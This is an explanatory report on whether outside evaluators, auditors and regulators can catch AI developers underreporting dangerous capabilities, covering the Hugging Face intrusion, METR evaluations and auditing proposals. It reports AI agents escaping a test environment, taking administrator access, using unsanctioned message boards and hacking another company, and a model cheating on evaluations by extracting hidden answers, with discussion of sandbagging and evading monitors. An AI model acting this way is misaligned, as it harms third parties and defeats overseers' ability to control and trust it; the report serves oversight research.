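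The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) had already reported in September that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, regarded this as a mistake. The complaint's opening paragraphs accuse OpenAI of failing to comply with "its own internal policies", much as the Midas Project had, but they do not mention GPT-5.3-Codex. They also accuse the company of misdescribing its safeguards, not its models' abilities. The state's case depends on OpenAI having known how capable the models were.

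OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Whatever a court decides about Hugging Face, no one has publicly ruled on the February allegation.

### Documents that came late or not at all

The 2025 disputes required less interpretation because outsiders only had to notice that a document was missing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro came out without its model card, Google said the release was experimental and documentation would follow. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul summit, and Google replied that it had kept them.

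The test results that Google left out of the first card included evidence that the model had crossed Google's early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google published them after the public had been using the model for more than three weeks. Even a short delay uses up some of the time that such a threshold is meant to provide, although Google itself reported the crossing and nobody has shown that the delay caused harm.

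OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no system card with GPT-4.1 that April, saying that the model was not a frontier model and therefore didn't need one. This was probably true in the sense that OpenAI had stronger models, but it meant the company was deciding which of its models the public could check. In May it opened a web page of safety scores that included GPT-4.1. The page covered matters such as refusals and invented facts, but gave no results for dangerous capabilities.

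xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, also without a system card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it in public, which is unusual among competitors. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. That left outsiders with his word that tests existed and no results to read until xAI published a card in late August, about six weeks after the release.

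Complaints of this kind take little effort to make and are hard to deny, and in two of the three cases the developer eventually published a card. On their own, they provide very little evidence about a model's capability.

### A score that was too high

OpenAI's o3 prompted the opposite complaint. In December 2024 the company announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when no other model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI, the research group that created FrontierMath, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%.

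Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have scored higher because it used more computing power or better software around the model, and pointed out that the two scores came from different versions of the problem set. It did not accuse OpenAI of making up the result. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower figure, close to Epoch's, for o3 with less computing power. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use, and ARC Prize, which runs another benchmark, confirmed that the public o3 was not the model it had tested in December. People were more suspicious because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems, and Epoch had not disclosed the funding until the day OpenAI announced o3.

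So both scores could be accurate, and the problem was that the headline number was given without its conditions. The 10% was the right figure for a reader who wanted to know what customers would get from o3. For a capability threshold, the higher figure is more useful because it is closer to the most OpenAI could get from its own technology. The public product scored less than half that in Epoch's test. Retesting a released model is the best check outsiders have on a developer's numbers, but here it would have led them to underestimate what the company had in-house.

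### How many agents hacked Hugging Face?

Public accounts of the July 2026 incident grew for months. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported OpenAI's disclosure that the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model were responsible. In August, a group of state attorneys general referred to "OpenAI's agent", in the singular, in a letter to the company (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). By November, the California complaint alleged that hundreds of agents had taken part. An outside inquiry put the number at about 700.

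These figures contradict each other less than they seem to. A model is the trained system, and an agent is a running copy of it with tools and a task, so two models can run as 700 agents. OpenAI's first statement could be accurate and still leave many readers thinking that only one or two agents were responsible. Some press coverage in July had already referred to multiple agents, and the attorneys general cited an example in their letter.

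OpenAI may not have known the number at first. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, and OpenAI maintains that it found out from Hugging Face. The state, however, alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out of the test environment, and that the company has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

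The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says the company answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the accusation as one of stonewalling. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the state is right, even an official with the power to demand documents had an incomplete account four months after the hack.

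The number of agents affects what the event shows about the models' capability. One agent working for days is evidence of long-range autonomy. Hundreds of agents working for the same two and a half days are evidence of coordination and a great deal of computing power, and each may have done only a small part of the work. Anyone who judged the models in July from the early accounts was relying on a description that didn't match what happened.

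### Did any case expose a hidden crossing?

The incident also came closer than any of the other cases to revealing an unreported crossing in an unreleased model. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, but several safety experts told Nolan that the hack appeared to meet the definition of Critical, the higher level. A model reaches Critical if it can find and build working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. At that level, the framework commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

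Calvin thought it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford, by then head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said if the hack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

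Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the models met the Critical threshold, but he identified the best argument against that conclusion. The framework requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws in the Hugging Face case may not have included the most severe kind, such as flaws that give an attacker control of the core of an operating system. The definition also refers to "many" systems, and hacking one company may not meet that condition. The second route to Critical does not require many targets, but it depends on whether the attack strategy was new and whether Hugging Face was well defended, both of which outsiders could dispute.

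OpenAI's later declaration that GPT-6 Astra was its first Critical model doesn't settle whether the unreleased model had reached that level in July. The unreleased model may have fallen short, or it may have been an earlier stage of Astra that OpenAI had not yet assessed or was still arguing about internally.

The hack weakened OpenAI's position on the misalignment safeguards. In February, the company had defended their absence by saying that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Models that ran for days without supervision would seem to have had that autonomy, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. The question is fair for the July models, but the hack doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model that wasn't involved.

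None of these disputes established that a developer had concealed a crossing in an unreleased model. Outsiders were good at catching missing documents, ambiguous wording and inflated scores, but nearly all of these concerned models that the public could already use. They learned of the unreleased model in July because it had attacked another company and OpenAI then acknowledged its involvement. If the model had stayed inside the test environment, critics would have had no documents to compare and nothing to retest. The lack of a proven case is therefore weak evidence that hidden crossings are rare, because a successfully hidden one would not lead to a dispute.

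The table sorts the cases by the five ways a crossing can go unreported. GPT-5.3-Codex appears twice, and o3 has its own row because its score erred in the other direction.

| Kind of underreporting | Case | What outsiders noticed | Unreported crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | GPT-4.1; Grok 4 until its card appeared | No system card at release | None shown; tests may have existed |
| Weak test | GPT-5.3-Codex, long-range autonomy | OpenAI had only proxy tests | Unresolved |
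| Favourable reading | GPT-5.3-Codex, misalignment safeguards | Framework and system card seemed to conflict | High cyber rating reported; autonomy disputed |
| Silence or delay | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Test results came weeks after release | Yes, of an early warning threshold, which Google then reported |
| Silence or delay | OpenAI's unreleased model of July 2026 | The hack seemed to fit the Critical definition | Alleged, not established |
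| Two accounts | Scale of the Hugging Face incident | Later counts far exceeded the early impression | Concerns an incident, not a threshold; intent not shown |
| None (overstatement) | o3 on FrontierMath | A retest gave about 10%, not 25% | No |

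## How much can outside evaluators see, and who sets the terms?

An outside evaluator already testing OpenAI's internal models might have learned of the unreleased model before it took part in the Hugging Face attack. Developers have begun to give evaluators access to internal models, sometimes for a couple of weeks before a release. Anthropic has had a standing arrangement since October, which includes desks in its office. Whether an evaluator could catch a developer crossing a capability milestone without reporting it depends on what the developer shows them and what the contract lets them publish.

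The table lists six kinds of access, from shallowest to deepest. Evaluators with the deeper kinds usually have the shallower ones too, though OpenAI once gave investigators more than a thousand records of a model at work without letting them use the model.

| Access | Underreporting it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | Weak tests, after release | Unreleased models |
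| Limited time before release | Missing or weak tests, shortly before release | Earlier internal use; stronger models kept back |
| Visible reasoning | Misleading scores from a model that cheats or holds back | What the company believes |
| Unreleased internal models | Silence about a model that may never come out | A better model that the company didn't supply |
| Internal records and staff interviews | Favourable readings; gaps between private and public accounts | Records that nobody requested or handed over |
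| Work inside the company | Silence and delay, while they are happening | Projects closed to ordinary staff |

### Testing a model before its release

An evaluator can test a released model without the developer's help and publish whatever it finds. But the test comes after the release and covers the product customers get, which may be weaker than what the company has in-house, as with o3. Evaluators who want to see more have to work with the developer. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer. The other three covered the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

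Outside evaluators who get access to a model before its release usually have a deadline. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. METR reportedly had 10 business days each for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. It did not intend the Opus 5.5 evaluation to verify compliance with a specific threshold. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected developing the experiments to take too long.

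Short deadlines matter because elicitation is slow. An evaluator with two weeks may spend much of that time just getting its tasks to run, and too little elicitation can make its score too low, just as it can for the developer.

Even with good access, evaluators can get results that are hard to interpret. For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the finished model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw reasoning. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

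METR's estimate depended on how it scored attempts that involved cheating. When it counted them as failures, which is its normal practice, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

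METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR was open about relying partly on the company's own numbers, and may well have been right, but a reader who saw only the conclusion would think it more independent than it was.

Access to a model's reasoning helps with some of these problems. A model may write that it has found a bug to exploit, or that it suspects a test and should not do too well. Without seeing the reasoning, an evaluator might mistake deliberate underperformance for a lack of ability. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the evaluation environment. METR approved of OpenAI's practice of not training against the reasoning, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. Outsiders have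 to trust that OpenAI follows this practice. METR also worried that a future model that seemed much better behaved might only have become better at avoiding detection. It thought a traditional pre-deployment evaluation could never settle that question, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

Later events show how much such an evaluation can miss. METR published its summary on June 26 and called it a reassuring sign that OpenAI's monitoring had found incidents and that the company had shared them. That same day, OpenAI's agents found out how to get full administrator access to an internal software store, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, though it may not have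 known this in June. In the July attack on Hugging Face, about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased model, and roughly 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR had tested.

### How does an evaluator know it has the best model?

METR had already tried a different approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of risks inside AI companies. Four companies took part (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and they let METR use their "most capable internal models" and read the models' raw reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard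 to shut down.

The assessment covered a fixed month, February 16 to March 16, and was not tied to any product launch. That makes it much better suited to thresholds about AI research than a release-based test. But its value for this purpose depends on whether the companies supplied their best models. An evaluator who queries a model over the internet sees only its answers and can't see what else the company is running.

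Evaluators can check whether a company's account is plausible. If its best reported internal model hardly beats the one it released six months earlier, either its research has stalled or it has another model it hasn't disclosed. Records that the company keeps for other reasons are better evidence. Usage logs show which model its engineers choose for difficult work, and computing records show which large training runs have finished. Interviews also help, since dozens of people usually know about a new model. None of this is proof, but to hide a model from an evaluator with access to all of it, a company would have to falsify records or get many staff to cooperate.

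A company could also get this wrong in good faith, because "most capable internal model" is a vague phrase. OpenAI described the main model in the Hugging Face attack as a research model not intended for production, and said during the inquiry that it was not available to its own researchers either. A company could leave out a model like that on the ground that nobody was using it. An evaluator would do better to ask for every model, at any stage of training, that had beaten the current product on a named set of tests by a given date.

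Evaluators still rely on the company's word for much of this information. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to questions from METR's pilot. For GPT-5 in 2025, METR used an "assurance checklist". Lucas Sato of METR later explained that the redactions from the published report included the checklist's specific wording and some further details, but that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. The wording still matters for working out what a company has committed itself to, because "we are not aware of a stronger model" is a weaker assurance than "we have not trained one".

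A written assurance has some value because it prevents the company from staying silent. A company hiding that its model has crossed a capability threshold has to tell a specific lie, and an employee who reads the statement may know it's false. The assurance is much less useful against honest mistakes. If the company's own tests were too weak to detect the crossing, it will sincerely give a false assurance.

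### What the Hugging Face investigators could see

The August inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how much outsiders can learn from records and interviews, and how much the terms can restrict them. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents used.

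OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models had taken part, what instructions they had received and whether they had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether its test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

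None of the seven questions was about whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. The investigators couldn't have tested for that, because they couldn't query the unreleased model and OpenAI redacted some context about its training and use. Several experts thought this model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The inquiry gave the public its best account of what copies of the model had done together, including things that Wijk and colleagues thought a single agent could not have managed, but it did not establish whether the model had reached that level.

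The inquiry is also a rare case of outsiders checking whether a company has given them everything. OpenAI originally invited Wijk and colleagues for two days. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the board. They expanded and revised their report significantly after each return visit. If OpenAI hadn't invited them back, the public report would have been less complete and less accurate.

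To find out what was still missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. This check is good at finding large gaps. If the missing agents had written 5% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of including none of their messages. If they had written only 1%, the chance would be 37%, so a few missing agents could easily go unnoticed. The messages and transcripts also both came from OpenAI, and the check wouldn't detect anything missing from both.

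The investigators also depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had taken part in the attack. There were too many transcripts for people to read in six days, so copies of the model read most of them. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

### Working inside the company

Longer stays let an evaluator look for things the company doesn't know about. METR's *Updates* describe two such stays in 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Later in the year, a METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found vulnerabilities that the companies hadn't known about and so couldn't have disclosed in a questionnaire.

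In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to verify that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started. The company was also working with SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself.

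Six METR employees now have Anthropic's equipment, space in its offices and use of its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This kind of access is the most likely to expose a developer's deliberate silence about reaching a milestone, because evaluators who work in the building every day can notice that engineers have switched to a new model and promptly ask about it. They can also keep a dated record of when staff first discussed reaching the milestone, which makes a delay in reporting easier to prove.

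Employee-like access covers only what employees can see. AI companies restrict their most sensitive projects to small groups, so an evaluator with ordinary permissions wouldn't see a model that ordinary researchers can't use. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, therefore asks for access equivalent to that of a company's "highly privileged employees". It also asks for private conversations with staff. These conversations depend on staff feeling free to talk, which may be harder at OpenAI since it dismissed three safety researchers in October, in a dispute that one of them linked to contact with METR.

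The letter welcomed frontier AI companies' calls for embedded evaluators and cited posts by the heads of Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. OpenAI's work with METR in 2026 has so far consisted of separate projects, including the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the Hugging Face inquiry and the three weeks with its monitoring system. After each project, a company can decide whether it wants another. Ending a standing arrangement, as Anthropic can, would attract more attention.

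### Who decides what the public reads

The most restrictive term lets the developer veto publication, so an evaluator may find evidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold and be unable to publish it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and the same condition applied to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and said that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation had not led it to change any conclusions or its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

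OpenAI's restraint so far in using its veto is only mildly reassuring, because the company had little reason to suppress METR's findings. METR found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement and GPT-5.6 Sol to be below the Critical threshold. The veto would matter if METR concluded that a model had crossed a threshold and OpenAI denied it, but no published case shows how OpenAI would behave then.

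The four companies in the early 2026 pilot could not veto the report. They saw a draft a week before publication, for notice only. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without METR announcing it. METR offered this to encourage companies to join, but the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to leave, so the published results may make the industry look better than it is. Readers also can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

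The power to redact is more common and easier to defend. METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check a report for sensitive technical details. Redaction does harm when readers don't know that anything is missing, so METR's recent reports include a redaction summary statement near the top. In the Hugging Face report, METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it. Such a statement warns readers when a conclusion rests on evidence they can't check, though it can't supply that evidence.

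In the pilot, METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that the companies had removed interesting supporting details without any notice in the text. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. The company can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. The evaluator may then be free to announce that a model has crossed a threshold but unable to show why. METR was close to this position in its October assessment of Anthropic's research pace.

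Payment is an obvious source of pressure, and METR mostly avoids it. It is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and declines gifts from employees of frontier developers. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But it accepts large amounts of free model use. The three investigators at OpenAI used roughly $400,000 of credit in six days, all of it from OpenAI. Nobody receives that credit as income, but an evaluator without it would have had to do a much smaller study or find the money elsewhere.

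METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. One reader of the report commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Most careful writers would drop such a claim anyway, but an evaluator who wants to be invited back may also begin to judge borderline claims as less defensible.

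The open letter covers most of these terms. Its signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control. Companies would face time limits on redaction and could redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators could report to a company's board without going through its managers, and would be protected against retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding. They could not do other significant business with the company, a requirement that is easier for a nonprofit to meet than for a large consulting firm.

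Evaluators have started to publish their own terms, which developers remain free to refuse. SecureBio's principles build on AEF-1, and METR publishes its principles for working with AI companies alongside a proposal for what they should let it examine. The proposal includes how much automation is speeding up capability growth inside a company, which is the question behind Anthropic's AI research threshold.

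### From invited guests to auditors

A more ambitious idea is to make this work a profession with common rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security and assess their practices against their own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and could ask for governance records, staff interviews and details of how it allocates computing power. The details about computing power would help establish whether a stronger model exists.

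The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give.

| Level | What auditors can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly particular systems, relying heavily on the company's information | The best of current practice; recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company more broadly | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
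| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

On this scale, no audit available today could rule out that a developer was knowingly hiding that it had crossed a capability milestone. Auditors working at AAL-1 or AAL-2 could still catch unintentional underreporting caused by a weak test or an overconfident reading of the results, because in those cases the developer isn't trying to mislead them.

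Auditors would also list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true, so a conclusion that a company's models were below a capability threshold would not carry over to a much stronger model three months later. The company could publish a redacted report only if its board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, received the full one. Someone outside management could then check whether managers had given the public a more reassuring account than the one they received from the auditors.

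Of the objections to outside access, developers take security most seriously. Each outsider with access to an unreleased model is another person a thief could target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, with only part of the team present. They add that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. These replies are good for documents but weaker for access to the model itself,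 which the company has to keep secure however many people use it.

Cost is less of an obstacle for companies that spend billions on computing. It may be a bigger obstacle for smaller developers, which is one reason to require less of them, as the proposal does. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate whatever they can, and they expect demand for audits to come from insurers and from government contracts that require one. A developer that pays for its own audit can look for a lenient auditor. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues would make audit terms the same for everyone, and they want urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

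There may not be enough qualified outside evaluators. METR, whose website lists 27 technical staff, has already placed six employees at Anthropic alone. Greenblatt, who represented a second organisation in the Hugging Face inquiry, is now also on METR's list. Brundage and colleagues propose consortia of specialised firms and a system of accreditation. These would use existing experts more efficiently and keep out bad auditors, but training new experts will take years, and the best-qualified people can earn far more at the companies they would audit.

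The same scarcity makes capture more likely, in which auditors come to share the outlook and interests of the companies they check. In a September post, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered no. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argued that the rules for financial auditors would probably force it to withdraw from work on Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long promoted work on the risks of AI. Those critics presumably expect evaluators to exaggerate the danger, while Gyges expects them to go easy on Anthropic.

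Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between an auditing firm and a developer. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Disclosure and waiting periods do little about the influence of friendships in a field this small. The supervisory body would address this better, because auditors who were too lenient could lose their accreditation.

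Gyges also objected to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. A bank can't tell its supervisors to leave, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. The companies' commitment in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators is also only a pledge. Governments have so far relied on the same small group of experts. The European AI Office pays METR for advice on how to assess loss-of-control risks, the UK's AI Security Institute is one of METR's funders and partners, and METR belongs to a consortium run by the US standards agency, NIST. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Legal authority would stop a developer from ending an inquiry it disliked, but it doesn't guarantee a full view, as California's complaint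 about OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas suggests.

Cotra (2026) raised a more basic doubt about auditing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that the science of loss-of-control risk is immature and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Financial auditors can apply accounting rules that took generations to develop. An AI auditor asked whether a model has doubled the pace of research would have to make a judgement much like the company's own, and if the evidence stayed secret, nobody else could learn from that judgement or correct it. This is a strong reason to push companies to publish more, but it applies less to the simpler facts that an investigation of underreporting needs, such as which models exist, which tests the company ran on them, and who had concluded what by which date. An auditor with access to the records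 could check those facts now.

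## What happened when outsiders checked Anthropic's AI research threshold?

METR has had to make that judgement about Anthropic. In 2026 it reviewed what the company wrote about automated research in its February and August risk reports, and from August to October it examined the pace of research inside the company. Readers can therefore compare Anthropic's public statements, its private writing and METR's conclusions. These reviews are the closest anyone has come to a public test of whether outsiders can detect that a developer has crossed a threshold without reporting it.

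### Sixteen employees and one question

In its February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, because the model couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company (an "L4"). Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an L4 within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five of the 16 initially chose a higher one.

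Anthropic contacted all five and then reported that "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But METR learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". In the original version of its review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no. The accurate result was fifteen people below 50% and one who hadn't directly answered, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

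METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, and none were critical. It considered the lowest answer option a significant problem because an employee who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 45%. Fifteen ticks could therefore have come from people who thought it very unlikely or from people who thought it almost as likely as not. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting staff write in any percentage.

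METR also doubted that staff could answer accurately. Its randomised trials of how AI affects developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's own estimates. This question was harder than most because staff had to judge what the model might do with better tools, and some may not have used the model much.

Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps. First, Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, such as biology, because it assumed AI would automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. Second, ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dramatic acceleration, and this gap was more serious for the threshold that came later. If AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could become much faster even if no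 researcher could be fully replaced.

METR called its remaining objections minor. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that it would help decide whether the model had reached "ASL-4", a stricter safety level. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards lower answers. The sample of sixteen people was also small. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model could do the job, a random sample of sixteen would have missed all of them about 19% of the time (0.9^16).

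Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied higher risk, so nobody asked the other eleven whether they had misread the question in the opposite direction. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. "Minor" still seems too mild a word, because the follow-ups turned an eleven-to-five split into apparent unanimity.

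METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. That public record existed only because Opus 4.6 was on sale, so an evaluator reviewing an equally weak argument about an internal model wouldn't have one.

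The review was also slow. METR received the private materials on March 6 and finished on April 27. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

### Progress speeds up in the spring

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured the pace of progress using AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index, designed by Epoch AI, combines models' results on many benchmarks into one score. To estimate acceleration, an analyst plots each model's score against its date, fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If models used to gain 15 points a year and now gain 29, progress is about 1.9 times as fast.

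According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the model's system card, the ratio for Mythos Preview was already between 1.86 and 4.3. Anthropic attributed the bend to human research. It had traced the gains to particular advances and interviewed the people behind them, and early claims of large contributions by AI didn't hold up when investigated. Anthropic also pointed out that the slope is based on scores that reflect the work that went into building each model, not what the model itself will contribute. This is true, but it means that any research speedup from Mythos Preview would appear in the index only once its successors existed.

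Anthropic's other reason was that its staff were about four times as productive with AI, which it considered well below what a doubling of progress would need. Arithmetic by Cotra supports this. In Anthropic's worked example, computing power and better algorithms contribute equally to progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If those two matter equally, in Cotra's simple model, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that speed takes about nine times the labour.

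In this model, multiplying labour by *L* makes overall progress (1 + √*L*) / 2 times as fast. Four times the labour therefore makes progress 1.5 times as fast, well below the threshold. The model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and Cotra thinks this means that reaching the threshold today would take about ten times the labour.

### The August report

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, covering its models as of July 15. The February survey question no longer determined whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Under the new wording, Anthropic would cross it if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation plausibly explained a substantial part of the doubling. In the long commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but fine. The revision addressed METR's complaint that AI could speed up research dramatically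 without replacing anyone.

The evidence on Model 2, the strongest model covered, was mixed. On AECI it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz took to be about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guessed that AECI understated Model 2's ability because Anthropic had built it for internal work and hadn't given it the usual range of general skills. If so, an index of general ability may be slow to reflect the improvements that matter most for the threshold.

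Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. That day, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relayed Anthropic's public message that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems, and that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

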